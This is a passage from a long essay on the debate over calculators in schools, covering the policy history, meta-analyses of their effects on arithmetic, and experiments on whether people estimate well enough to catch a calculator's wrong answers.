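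The council went further in its 1989 standards, which recommended that calculators be available to all students at all times. *Math Group Issues 'Standards' To Update Curricula* (Rothman, 1989) describes a three-year effort in which a draft went to some 10,000 teachers, specialists and publishers. The largely economic case for change was that workers and citizens in an "Information Age" would need to reason with mathematics more than to compute on paper. This may have been a good reason to change what schools taught, but it was not evidence about what would happen to pupils who always had a calculator.

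Few schools gave pupils that much access. In *Calculators and Computers*, a report from the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), teachers reported that 3 percent of fourth-graders and 19 percent of eighth-graders had unrestricted use of calculators. Teachers never asked 47 percent of the fourth-graders to use one in mathematics class. Critics and reformers were often arguing about the effects of a policy that most young children had never experienced.

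### Calculators enter the SAT

College entrance exams put more pressure on high schools than the council's advice did. In autumn 1990, the trustees of the College Board, which runs the SAT, voted to allow calculators on the test from spring 1994. Pitsch (1990) reports in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test* that questions about calculators and a dispute over a proposed essay had delayed the vote by several weeks.

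The board tried out the revised exam on more than half a million students, according to Education Week (1994). This was far more evidence than most school systems gathered. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) examined how calculators changed the difficulty of questions and whether scores from different versions of the test remained comparable. An exam board needs this information, but it doesn't show what years of calculator use do to a student's arithmetic or her willingness to doubt a result.

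The reformers' case for calculators in exams was partly about fairness. In the College Board's magazine in 1991, Countryman and Wilson argued that optional use favoured students whose families could afford better machines, and that school districts would have to provide calculators if exams required them. They also rejected the rule of basics first, calling it "unwise" to make students prove their proficiency before using a calculator. Instead, they wanted teachers to train students to judge whether the calculator's results were reasonable.

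### California turns back

By the late 1990s, parents in California were protesting against math they considered diluted. Minnesota Daily's *California parents protest dumbed down math* reports that critics traced the curriculum to NCTM's 1989 standards. The state was writing its own new standards, and a 1998 draft of the accompanying framework, excerpted in NCTM's debate issue, recommended no calculators in classrooms before grade 6. The state's tests excluded calculators through grade 11.

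The draft held that every student should know a body of mathematics "independent of technology," a judgment about what mathematics is for that no experiment could refute. It also cited the Third International Mathematics and Science Study, which had compared eighth-graders across countries. In three of the five top-scoring countries (Belgium, Korea and Japan), most students rarely or never used calculators in mathematics classes. In ten of the eleven countries that scored below the international average, more than 65 percent used them at least several times a week. The draft conceded that this did not prove harm, but said it "would be folly to ignore" the pattern.

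They were overinterpreting the data. Foxman and Duffin had explained in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* in 1997 why the data could not settle the matter. Eighth-graders in high-scoring Singapore and Hong Kong used calculators a lot, but schools there first introduced them in that grade, so a survey of eighth-graders revealed little about their earlier schooling. Starting late could still have helped, but the comparison did not separate its effect from the effects of other differences between countries. France and the former Soviet Union had also scored well in a 1991 comparison without banning calculators.

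The draft excerpts present this pattern as an argument against calculators but do not evaluate the classroom experiments that reformers cited. Lee Stiff, the council's president from 2000 to 2002, used those experiments to argue against banning calculators in elementary schools and said that schools should prepare teachers better instead.

California's State Board of Education adopted the framework in December 1998. The published version, the California Department of Education's *Mathematics Framework for California Public Schools* (2000), defines proficiency as including quick and accurate computation with and without computational tools. Critics could also judge textbooks against it. NYC HOLD's *Weaknesses of Everyday Mathematics K-3* (2000) lists "excessive and detrimental" calculator use among the reasons to reject a series for the youngest pupils.

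### England tries the opposite order

England had moved towards calculators earlier and more officially. By 1978, most examination boards allowed them in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. In 1982, a government committee under W. H. Cockcroft asked the boards to let all pupils use them in exams by 1985. Foxman and Duffin report that the committee saw the mostly American research as strong evidence that calculators did not harm basic computation. The committee also found that many teachers resisted their use, even in secondary schools.

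The Calculator-Aware Number project then tested the reformers' position in a much purer form than American policy ever did. It began in 1986 under the mathematics educator Hilary Shuard as part of a larger primary school curriculum project. Children could explore with calculators from the age of six, and teachers did not teach the standard written methods for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Pupils were supposed to develop mental methods, and teachers adopted a more open-ended style.

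Janet Duffin, the project's evaluator, reported that many children met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual and worked with more realistic figures. Their mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use. These results count against the prediction that early access must destroy a feel for number. But the project ran in a limited number of schools that had agreed to take part and received extra support, and its design included no comparison classes. Children might have benefited as much from the new teaching as from the calculators. A similar Australian project in the early 1990s included comparison classes and reported similar results.

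Foxman and Duffin concluded that there were two "proven routes" to skill with numbers: develop mental calculation before allowing calculators, or develop the two together, as the English project had. "Proven" is too strong a word for the project's results, especially since one of the two had evaluated it. They also noted that Britain had tried neither route widely. Surveys found that primary teachers who said they supported calculators were reluctant to use them in class.

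English pupils' scores on number fell between 1982 and 1987, while calculators became more available, but scores on some other topics, such as probability and statistics, rose. Foxman and Duffin add that number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were generally available in schools, and that pupils with higher scores tended to have more experience with calculators. Family wealth might explain both the higher scores and the greater experience, so this link does not show that calculators helped.

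Opinion turned against calculators anyway. In the mid-1990s, university teachers complained about the mathematics of new undergraduates, and the mathematician Anthony Gardiner blamed calculators for a collapse of arithmetical fluency among even the best students. He based this on marking thousands of competition papers, which gave him a good view of how strong pupils' work had changed but no way to isolate the cause. By 1997, the authorities had withdrawn calculators from some papers in national tests and examinations.

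In 2014, the government removed calculators from the main national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds. Ministers argued that children should be confident in written and mental arithmetic before relying on calculators, and pointed to high-scoring countries that restricted them. Foxman and Duffin had questioned much the same inference from international comparisons in 1997. Ministers also left aside the Calculator-Aware Number project, the country's own attempt to build that confidence while children had calculators available.

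### Where "basics first" came from

Most school systems settled on a similar compromise, in which pupils learn number facts and basic written methods first, use calculators more freely later, and take some tests without them. The Scottish committee had recommended most of this in 1977. It wanted pupils to use calculators only after reaching "a substantial degree" of arithmetical understanding and competence. It argued that remembering 7 × 9 is quicker than keying it in, that people will not always have a calculator within reach, and that a calculator is much less useful for seeing that 35 is 7 × 5 than for finding 7 × 5.

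In the council's 1999 debate issue, Swedish school and university teachers set out a more detailed division between hand and calculator work for students heading for mathematical degrees. Students should be able to differentiate basic functions by hand, for example, but could use a graphing calculator to find the numerical value of a derivative. The teachers considered setting up and interpreting an integral more important than calculating it exactly.

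The council came to stress the same balance, saying in a 2005 statement that teachers should help students learn when to use a calculator, paper or mental arithmetic. Its president called this a clarification of what the council had always believed. In *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005), Martha Schwartz, a founder of the campaign group Mathematically Correct, said she saw the document as "a political statement". Both had a point, since the 1980 recommendations do include the caveat about early grades, but the 1989 call for calculators at all times made it easy to miss.

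Large majorities already favoured learning written methods first in 1979, before the most influential reviews of the experiments appeared, so research was not the main source of this compromise. Suydam concluded that same year that calculators did no harm to written calculation provided pupils had learned the basics first. That finding supported the compromise, but it could not show that the order was necessary without a comparison with early access. The projects that tried early access reported good results.

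Falling prices forced schools to choose a policy, because pupils would have calculators whatever teachers thought of them. The preference for teaching basics first came mostly from teachers and parents, and politics helped decide how strict the rules became. Everill describes how the American dispute became partisan, with Republicans more often favouring basics and Democrats reform. Research helped reformers resist a complete ban, but it had much less influence on decisions about the age at which pupils should start using calculators.

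The argument continued after the compromise. In a 2005 review quoted by The Hechinger Report, the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation, a critic of state standards, objected that calculators let children "arrive at answers without thinking". In 2008, the council still called calculators vital to a high-quality mathematics education, while a US advisory panel warned that they could harm fluency to the degree that they kept pupils from learning to recall basic facts automatically.

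### The rules in 2025 and 2026

England still applies the compromise strictly to young children. Its 11-year-olds take all their national mathematics papers without calculators, and the national curriculum advises schools to introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only if pupils' written and mental arithmetic is secure. At 16, students take one GCSE mathematics paper without a calculator and two with one.

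California has softened its position. The California Department of Education's *Technology in the Teaching of Mathematics* (2015), a chapter of the framework the state adopted in 2013, describes technology as a way to simplify computation and help students see mathematical relationships. The state's tests still don't allow calculators in grades 3 to 5, but from grade 6 they provide one on screen for some questions. The SAT has moved further. It had a no-calculator section from 2016, but the digital version American students have taken since 2024 allows calculators throughout the mathematics section and includes a graphing calculator on screen.

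An exam without calculators tests whether students have kept a skill, and an exam with them tests whether students can solve problems using a working calculator. Estimation questions come closer to testing whether a student would notice a wrong result, but they usually tell her to estimate, so they don't show whether she would check a calculator's answer without being told to.

Exam rules also affect which calculators stay in use. Teachers and exam boards still accept Texas Instruments' TI-84 Plus, a graphing calculator from 2004, and Everill attributes this partly to the company's long work with teachers and textbook publishers. The calculator's limits are also an advantage in exams, because students cannot use it to consult the internet or an AI system.

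## Did calculators weaken arithmetic?

From the 1970s, researchers tested the critics' prediction that pupils would lose their written arithmetic, and reviewers at first just counted how many studies favoured calculators. Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000) describes a 1982 count by Suydam in which 79 percent of 75 studies did. But a result seems to have counted as favourable if the calculator group scored at least as high as the other group, so the figure doesn't show how many groups gained. A count also gives a trial with 20 pupils as much weight as one with 500.

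Meta-analysis deals with both problems. The reviewer converts the results into effect sizes and averages them, giving more weight to larger samples. In this research, a positive effect size means the calculator group did better. An effect of 0.3 would move an average pupil up to about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group.

### Seventy-nine reports and an exception in Grade 4

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 reports on school pupils, mostly in grades 3 to 9. In each, one group used calculators in lessons and another covered the same mathematics without them. Hembree published the results with Donald Dessart in 1986. About 70 percent of the later studies that Ellington collected refer to Hembree's work.

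Hembree separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. On tests without calculators, pupils of average ability who had used them in lessons did better than those who had not, on both plain exercises and word problems. Pupils of high and low ability did no better or worse for having used them.

The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage written arithmetic skills. Hembree and Dessart later took this as a reminder that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times, in all places."

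Many American pupils of that age are still learning multiplication facts and written methods, so a calculator could displace practice they need. The result could also be a fluke. Even if calculators had no effect in any grade, a reviewer who tested ten grades separately at the usual 5 percent level would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A smaller meta-analysis by Brian Smith in 1997 found no significant effect on achievement in grades 4 to 6. Ellington pooled kindergarten to Grade 5, so her work doesn't settle whether the effect is real.

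### Ellington's update

Ellington's dissertation covers 53 studies from 1983 to 2000, and the version she published in 2003 covers 54. The pupils in these studies were older than those in Hembree's, with nearly 70 percent of the studies including at least one of grades 8 to 12. Almost half the studies involved graphing calculators. In most of Hembree's studies, pupils used calculators to compute and to check written work, but in two-thirds of Ellington's, teachers used them to teach mathematical ideas.

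Her average effects depended a good deal on whether pupils had a calculator during the test.

| Skill and group | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability groups | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Computation, mixed-ability groups | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.32 (includes some high-ability groups) |
| Computation, high-ability groups | −0.31 (results too varied to test) | no separate figure |
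| Understanding of concepts | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.16 mixed ability, 0.38 high ability |
| Problem solving | 0.12 | 0.20 in grades 6–12, −0.14 for low ability (not significant) |

Weaker pupils who had used calculators in lessons did better at computation on tests without them than weaker pupils who had not. Critics had predicted the opposite, though Ellington calculated that ten more studies finding no effect would make the result non-significant. In mixed-ability groups, the difference was close to zero.

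The results for the strongest pupils are less reassuring. Ten effects on their written computation ranged from −1.33 to 0.54, and Ellington acknowledged that calculators might have held these pupils back. On a broader measure of basic skills, the average effect was −0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.48 to 0.01, so nearly all the true effects that fit the data reasonably well are negative. However, the average would have been less negative if Ellington had not excluded one strongly positive result as an outlier.

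Graphing calculators also had a negative average effect on written computation, at −0.27. The effect was statistically significant but came from only four results. At least two of those were for high-ability groups, so this is partly the same evidence. On the broader measure of basic skills, pupils with graphing calculators did better by 0.18.

Ellington nevertheless concluded that pupils at every ability level kept their written skills, whichever type of calculator they used. Her figures support this for weaker pupils and mixed classes, but they don't rule out a moderate loss for the strongest pupils.

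### How much of a score belongs to the machine

Scores on tests with calculators are a much weaker measure of what pupils can do themselves. In *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, Boyle and Farreras (2015) randomly assigned 200 American students to take a ten-question arithmetic test with or without a basic calculator. In the calculator group, 56 percent got every question right, compared with 33 percent in the other group. The average scores were 9.40 and 8.49, an effect size of about 0.7, which is larger than any in Ellington's table. The experiment included no teaching, so the difference came from having the calculator during the test.

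All 103 students with calculators got 92 × 34 right, while 22 of the 97 without them got it wrong. Calculators helped much less when students had to work out how much Jane and Mary had together if Jane had $2.75 and Mary had 95 cents more. Eighteen students with calculators and 20 without got that question wrong. Calculators prevented arithmetic slips but not most mistakes about what to calculate. Across both groups, 54 percent of students believed they had answered all ten questions correctly, but 45 percent had.

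Boyle and Farreras argue that banning calculators leads to underestimating students' mathematical performance. That is reasonable if performance means solving problems with the tools people normally have. But judging whether a student could catch a calculator's mistake requires knowing what the student can do without it.

### Short trials in ordinary lessons

Ellington did not exclude any study for poor design. In about four out of ten of the studies, pupils used calculators for 30 school days or fewer before the test. Researchers usually compared existing classes instead of assigning pupils individually. In one trial, *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, 175 sixth-graders studied for 25 days in only six classes, four with calculators and two without. With so few classes, one unusually good teacher could produce a difference that looks like an effect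 of the calculator.

Trials like these cannot detect a small loss that builds up over years. If *N* pupils are split equally between two groups, the 95 percent interval extends about

3.9 / √*N*

on either side of the estimated effect. Suppose calculators lowered written skill by 0.05 a year. If the loss accumulated steadily, it would reach 0.5 after ten years of school, enough to take an average pupil down to the 31st percentile. Yet a one-year trial that measured the effect as exactly 0.05 would need more than 6,000 pupils before its interval excluded zero, and more still to allow for differences between classes. There is no particular reason to think the loss is 0.05 a year, but the trials could easily have missed it.

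The comparison groups probably used calculators too. By the 1980s almost every American home had one, so students who had none in class could still use them for homework. This would make the difference between the groups smaller, whether calculators help or harm.

Most of the trials also added calculators to ordinary teaching. Pupils kept learning and practising written methods, so the results do not show what would happen if schools stopped teaching those methods, as Ralston wanted. Ellington separately analysed a few studies in which the calculator group also had specially written materials. Their seven results on problem solving averaged 0.71, far higher than with ordinary lessons. But the comparison group had neither the calculators nor the materials, so the gain could have come from the materials.

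Meta-analyses of published articles can exaggerate an effect because journals tend to publish striking results. This is less of a worry with Ellington's meta-analysis because 34 of its 53 studies were doctoral dissertations, which university libraries keep whatever their results.

### The 2008 panel and later reviews

The National Mathematics Advisory Panel (2008), a group advising the US government, was much more selective. Only 11 calculator studies met its standards, and nearly all of them were more than 20 years old. These studies showed little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year. The panel asked for better research, including studies of long-term effects, and advised against allowing calculators on tests of computation.

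Its warning about fluency was conditional. Hardly anyone would dispute that calculators do harm if they keep pupils from learning number facts, but people disagree about whether calculators have that effect. The 11 studies were too short and too old to show whether they do for children who grow up with calculators.

A 2018 English review was more positive. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* reports that calculators can improve pupils' fluency and understanding if teachers use them thoughtfully, particularly with younger pupils. According to a summary in TeachingTimes, pupils can learn to regulate their calculator use, so that they use them less but better. That would be valuable for oversight, because deciding when to use a tool requires some judgment about what one can do without it.

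NCTM's *Calculator Use*, a synthesis of nearly 200 studies, goes further, concluding that calculators do not contribute to "any negative outcomes" for skills. That conclusion is too strong, given the Grade 4 result and Ellington's figures for graphing calculators, and it comes from an organization that had recommended calculators since 1974. The agreement between reviews is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the same studies appear in more than one review, as Ellington points out about the earlier ones.

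### Retention, transfer and estimation

An adult who checks a bill or a chatbot's sum may have learned the arithmetic decades earlier, from exercises unlike the bill. Checking therefore depends on retention (keeping a skill after the teaching ends) and transfer (using it on problems unlike those practised), which a test at the end of a unit does not measure.

Only three of Ellington's 53 studies tested pupils again after a delay, and the longest delay was 12 weeks. These three studies provided four effect sizes for basic skills tested without calculators. All four were negative, with an average of −0.14 and an interval from −0.39 to 0.11. Ellington reads this as no difference between the groups, but a loss of 0.28 would fit the data as well as no loss.

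By the formula above, an interval that wide corresponds to about 240 pupils. The same average from about 800 pupils would have been statistically significant. So the finding is weak mainly because researchers rarely retested pupils. On delayed tests with calculators, the five results for basic skills ranged from −0.40 to 1.32, too wide a spread for the average to mean much.

Ellington found three effect sizes for transfer, two for basic skills and one for problem solving, so she did not analyze them. All three came from tests on which pupils could use calculators. She recommended more research on whether skills carry over to other areas of mathematics and to life outside it.

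She had also planned to analyse estimation, but none of her studies reported data on it. Hembree had found a positive effect that was not statistically significant. This gap may matter most for oversight. If someone entering the Scottish committee's calculation, 19.35 × 21.77, leaves out the first decimal point, the calculator shows 42,124.95. A person who expects about 400 will see that this is about a hundred times too big, but someone who is good at long multiplication and doesn't estimate will see it only by redoing the calculation.

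Written arithmetic and estimation are related, since both draw on knowing number facts, but doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Foxman and Duffin point out that the reassuring early American findings were about pencil-and-paper methods, not mental calculation, a distinction people often miss. People mostly estimate in their heads, so most of that research didn't test the kind of arithmetic that estimation uses.

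### Trying first and looking second

Comparisons of whole classes also reveal little about whether it matters if a pupil attempts a problem before seeing the answer. Psychologists have studied this more directly and found that people usually remember something better if they produced it themselves than if they read it, which is called the *generation effect*. In a typical experiment, some participants complete a word from a clue and its first letter while others read the whole word, and those who completed it remember it better.

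*When Generating Answers Benefits Arithmetic Skill* (Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz, 2008) compared two ways of practising multiplication in third-grade classrooms. For one class period, some children worked out the answers to problems and others read them from a calculator. The children then took a test that included problems they had not practised. Among children who had known little multiplication beforehand, those who had worked out the answers did better. This advantage was smaller for children who already knew more multiplication.

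Children who know their times tables lose little by reading 7 × 8 = 56 from a screen. Children who don't yet know them learn by working out the answer, so novices lost the most by using calculators. They were also the least able to judge the calculator's answers.

People working out an answer may first try to remember it and then calculate it, and reading the answer off a calculator skips both steps. In *Calculator Use Need Not Undermine Direct-Access Ability*, Pyke and LeFevre (2011) studied how much each step contributes to remembering the answer later. Because adults already know most simple sums by heart, they taught adults an unfamiliar arithmetic of letters, in which A + 3 = D. Trying to recall the answer before using a calculator removed much of the disadvantage of using one. This suggests that a calculator need not weaken memory for facts if people try to remember the answer first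 and then use the calculator to check it.

The result for third-graders seems to conflict with Ellington's finding that calculators helped weaker pupils most. But the pupils she studied generally used calculators alongside ordinary practice, whereas the third-graders who read answers from a calculator worked nothing out themselves during that period. Weaker pupils may benefit from a machine that corrects their attempts but lose out when they use it instead of trying. This would explain both results, although neither study tested it.

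Trying first also gives a pupil an answer to compare with the calculator's, and even a rough attempt would expose a misplaced decimal point. But the experiments measured how well people knew the arithmetic afterwards, not whether they noticed wrong answers from a calculator.

These findings give some support to teaching the basics before allowing calculators, since children who already knew more multiplication lost less by using the calculator. But they don't prove that schools should do this, because the experiments tested what people did with each problem during a short period of practice, not which years pupils should spend without calculators. The findings are equally compatible with giving a seven-year-old a calculator and requiring the child to guess each answer before pressing the equals key.

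### How the predictions fared

The critics' main prediction was a general collapse of written arithmetic, which did not happen in the trials. After using calculators for weeks or months, pupils could usually do written arithmetic without them about as well as other pupils, and weaker pupils often did better. The best evidence for the critics is narrower: the Grade 4 result, the doubtful figures for strong pupils, and the third-graders who learned less multiplication by reading answers than by working them out. The critics' prediction that pupils would become helpless without a calculator failed over months, but no study in these reviews followed pupils long enough to test it over a lifetime.

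Reformers were right that schools could introduce calculators without an immediate loss of skill for most pupils, but the benefits were smaller than they had promised. Problem solving on tests without calculators improved by an effect size of 0.12, which would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Hembree found that pupils who used calculators liked mathematics more. In Ellington's later studies, the effects on attitudes were not significant up to Grade 8 (0.05) or in high school (0.11), although graphing calculators had a larger effect (0.38).

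Reformers had also hoped to spend the time calculators saved on reasoning and realistic problems. Most of the trials could not test this, because researchers kept the lessons the same for both groups to isolate the calculator's effect. The large gains with special materials fit the reformers' hopes, but those studies can't separate the effect of better teaching from that of the calculator.

The dispute between Saxon and Ralston over whether drill or free use of calculators better develops number sense also remains open. Saxon could cite evidence that pupils learn facts by working out answers, and Ralston could cite evidence that most pupils kept their written skills while using calculators. Settling the dispute would require firm results on estimation, which the meta-analyses don't have.

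## What lets a person notice that a calculator is wrong?

A calculator displays wrong answers the same way it displays right ones, so a person needs something to compare the answer with to notice a mistake. This could be a rough estimate, a fact she remembers or some knowledge of what the number stands for, and most of it comes from number sense.

In an influential 1992 definition, Alistair McIntosh, Barbara Reys and Robert Reys described number sense as a general understanding of numbers and operations, together with the ability and inclination to use it flexibly. It includes a tendency to check whether a result is sensible, so a person who can estimate but never thinks to do so lacks part of number sense. This seems common. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, cite studies in which students almost never made a rough estimate before calculating and tended not to evaluate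 their answers afterwards.

### Bounding and estimating

The three psychologists also ran experiments in which they programmed an on-screen calculator to give college students wrong answers. Two of the problems they used show what checking a calculator's answer involves.

One problem was 0.5 × 0.9, for which the calculator showed 3.45. Multiplying by 0.5 takes half of a number, and half of 0.9 is less than 0.9, so 3.45 is impossible. This check, called bounding, takes almost no arithmetic and can be done without finding the exact answer, 0.45, but it requires knowing what multiplying by a decimal does. Someone who has learned from whole numbers that multiplying makes things bigger would see nothing odd in 3.45.

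A loose bound lets many errors through. If a student pressed 6 instead of 5, a working calculator would show 0.54, which is also below 1. A student who reasoned that half of something less than 1 must be less than 0.5 would catch that slip.

The other problem was 6,766 ÷ 12. Dividing by 10 gives about 677, so dividing by 12 must give less. A closer estimate uses numbers that divide easily. Since 6,600 ÷ 12 is 550 and 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, the answer, 563.83, must lie between 550 and 600. In one experiment the calculator showed 648, which passes the first check but fails the second. Later experiments added 120 percent to the right answer, giving about 1,240, which fails both checks.

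Checking by powers of ten is quicker still. In *Estimation techniques for arithmetic*, Levin (1981) gives the example of 0.0034 × 64,534. The first number is below 0.01 and the second is below 100,000, so the product is below 1,000, and a display of 2,194.156 must be wrong. The right answer is about 219, but the check would also accept 21.9, which is wrong by the same factor of ten. Levin argued that cheap calculators had removed much of the reason for teaching written methods but had made estimation more valuable, because people would need it to judge whether a result was reasonable.

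### How well do people estimate?

American 13-year-olds were poor at estimating answers when calculators were spreading through schools. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) reports national results in which 24 percent chose the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8, which is about 2 because each fraction is nearly 1. Only 21 percent chose the right estimate for 3.04 × 5.3. Each question had four options, so pupils would have done about as well by guessing.

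Even a correct answer on such a test may not show that a student can estimate, because many students work out the exact answer and then round it. According to Craghead, a few extra seconds per question change the scores dramatically. Working out the exact answer first is a poor way to check a calculator, because the student has to redo the whole calculation.

Estimates can also be badly wrong. *Solving Math Problems Approximately* (Ganor-Stern, 2016) describes earlier work in which people estimated products of two-digit numbers. Answers with the wrong number of digits, such as 320 for 85 × 43 (which is 3,655), made up 52 percent of sixth-graders' estimates, 28 percent of eighth-graders' and 9 percent of adults'. Most were about ten times too small. A sixth-grader who compared such an estimate with a calculator's correct answer would find a large mismatch and be wise to believe the calculator.

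People do better when they only have to judge a number they are given, which is closer to what checking a calculator requires. In the 2016 experiment, 28 fourth-graders, 28 sixth-graders and 28 college students in Israel saw a multiplication problem with a reference number below it and judged whether the answer was larger or smaller than that number. If they had guessed, they would have been wrong half the time.

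| Errors by | Reference number off by a factor of about five | Reference number off by a factor of about two |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-graders | 15% | 28% |
| Sixth-graders | 14% | 20% |
| College students | 14% | 18% |

Even adults got about one judgment in seven wrong when the reference number was five times too large or too small, although they had nothing else to attend to. Errors were more frequent when the reference number was too large (21 percent) than when it was too small (15 percent). In a later experiment, the difference was four percentage points and of borderline significance. If the pattern holds for calculators, people will be slightly worse at catching a display that is too high than one that is too low.

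Ganor-Stern (2018), in *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?*, tested whether people who calculate well also estimate well by giving 99 children and 25 college students both kinds of task. Fourth-graders got 36 percent of the exact multiplication problems right and college students got 62 percent, but every age group got about 80 percent right on estimation.

The correlation between accuracy in exact calculation and accuracy in estimation was 0.35, where 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly. Differences in exact calculation therefore account for about 12 percent of the differences in estimation. Neither test was perfectly reliable, but correcting for that raises the correlation only to about 0.42. Among the college students it was 0.53, so the two skills may be more closely connected in adults, but 25 students are too few to be sure.

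In *The relationship between estimation skill and computational ability of students*, Dolma (2002) gave 241 pupils in Perth, Australia, one test to estimate and another to work out in writing, using the same items. The scores correlated positively in all three year groups, and Dolma concluded that a good estimator can also compute well. That is compatible with Ganor-Stern's result, which was also a positive correlation (0.35). *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the brain handles estimation and exact calculation in the same way. A person can be good at one and poor at the other, which matters for oversight because the classroom trials of calculators hardly tested estimation.

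### Does number sense depend on knowing facts by heart?

A person has to know that 12 × 6 is 72 to place 6,766 ÷ 12 between 550 and 600, but can estimate bounds for 0.5 × 0.9 without recalling a multiplication fact. People who study mathematics teaching have long disagreed about how much number sense depends on facts that children can recall instantly.

Jo Boaler, a professor of mathematics education at Stanford, thinks number sense comes from working on rich problems. According to The Hechinger Report's *Should we stop making kids memorize times tables*, she considers flash cards, timed exercises and repetitive worksheets unhelpful and damaging. She doesn't dismiss math facts, but thinks children learn them best by understanding them and using them in varied situations, and that "drilling without understanding is harmful."

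*Fluency Without Fear* (Boaler, 2015) begins with Stephen Byers, a British politician who gave 54 as the answer to 7 × 8 in an interview. Boaler calls the error harmless and regrets the ridicule and the calls for more memorization that followed. It was harmless in an interview, but an estimate would rarely expose the same error on a calculator, because 54 is only two away from 56. Checking that the answer is even wouldn't expose it either. A person would have to remember the product or work it out, for instance by adding 7 to 7 × 7.

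McNeil, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency*, defend memorization but argue that it doesn't have to come at the expense of understanding. In their account, children start with intuitions about number that they can't explain, such as that order doesn't matter in addition, and gradually learn to put them into words. Practice then makes facts and strategies automatic, which frees attention for harder problems. Discussion reconnects those facts and strategies to the reasons behind them. The researchers count noticing and using relationships between numbers as part of fluency, along with quick recall.

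McNeil told Education Week that most people in the field already say children need both, but this gives teachers nothing to act on. The review therefore specifies an order. Teachers should check early that children understand numbers, teach strategies explicitly and have children practise recalling facts. They should set time limits only once children answer accurately, and leave enough time for discussion. Daniel Ansari, a co-author, described learning arithmetic to Western News (2025) as "a developmental process that starts with building facts." *Science Explains How Children Best Learn Math*, a summary from the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, starts the cycle with conceptual understanding instead. Ansari and his co-authors disagree with Boaler largely about timed practice, which she regards as harmful and they regard as useful at the right moment.

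Levin's work gives some support to the idea that people can develop a feel for size without the times tables. He cites a study of poker players who had to combine a 70 percent chance with a 50 percent chance. Some imagined a whole quantity, took 70 percent of it and then half of that, and judged how much of the original was left. Levin illustrates the method with a line, on which the remaining piece is about a third of the original length. Ten-year-olds who played a computer game Levin helped develop needed ten rounds or fewer to learn to read positions on a number line to within 3 percent. But nobody asked the children to judge a calculator's answer.

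Ganor-Stern's 2016 experiment also bears on the dispute, because it recorded how people reached their judgments. Fourth-graders relied on a sense of magnitude, without calculating, in 62 percent of trials. College students did so in 25 percent and otherwise mostly rounded the numbers and multiplied. The two groups were about equally accurate when the reference number was off by a factor of five, but the college students did clearly better when it was off by a factor of two. Facts and practised methods probably help people catch smaller errors, while a rough sense of size is enough for many of the large ones. None of this research measured how often people notice errors they aren't looking for, but experiments with rigged calculators did.

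### When good estimators blamed themselves

Robert Reys, Barbara Bestgen and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in 1980. According to Craghead, they wired a calculator to give incorrect answers and asked students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates with it. The participants usually accepted the calculator's answers and assumed their own estimates were wrong.

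These people had the skill that the Scottish committee and other advocates of estimation wanted schools to teach, and they had already used it when the wrong answer appeared. To notice a calculator's error, a person therefore has to see that the display conflicts with what she expected, and then decide that the display is wrong. Better estimation helps with the first step, but it helps with the second only if she trusts her estimate. More than half of the calculus students in McCulloch and colleagues' survey said they would trust the calculator in such a conflict.

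Bob Glasgow and Barbara Reys returned to the question in 1998 in *The Authority of the Calculator in the Minds of College Students*. LaCour and colleagues cite it as a test of how far highly numerate people defer to calculators, but they wanted to study the slightly different question of what makes people notice a wrong answer when they haven't made an estimate and aren't trying to check.

### A grandmother aged 60, then 114

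For their first study, they recruited 240 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, who believed they were testing a tutoring program. Everyone worked on six problems with an optional on-screen calculator. The calculator worked properly for half of the students, but for the others it added 15 percent to the answers to the third and fifth problems, so that 1994 − 1942 came to 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 came to 648.

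The researchers used keystrokes to decide whether a student was suspicious on each problem. They counted her as suspicious if she *overrode* the calculator, meaning she typed in the whole problem, saw the wrong answer and submitted the right one, or if she *rechecked*, meaning she typed in the problem at least twice. Students with working calculators almost never rechecked, and at least 86 percent of them got each of the two answers right, so the problems were not hard to do with a calculator.

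This measure only approximates a detection rate. A student who rechecked, saw 60 again and submitted it counted as suspicious even though she missed the error, while one who felt a moment's doubt but did nothing did not. The figures also leave out students who did the problem without the calculator, some of whom might have noticed the error at once.

The second study had 120 participants and the third 122, all from Texas Tech University. The researchers raised the error to 120 percent after smaller increases made little difference in pilot tests. They also added two problems where the calculator's answer broke a basic rule. It gave a negative answer for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. Students in the third study could win a prize for doing well. The table shows how many of the participants who used the calculator on each problem showed suspicion.

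| Problem | Study 1: 15% too high | Study 2: larger errors | Study 3: larger errors and a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 (wrong sign) | not included | 42 of 72 | 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (shown as 3.45) | not included | 26 of 99 | 36 of 94 |

In the first study, most students accepted that 1994 − 1942 is 60, although 1942 plus 60 is 2002. Perhaps an error of 15 percent was too small to stand out. Ganor-Stern's participants often went wrong when judging far larger errors.

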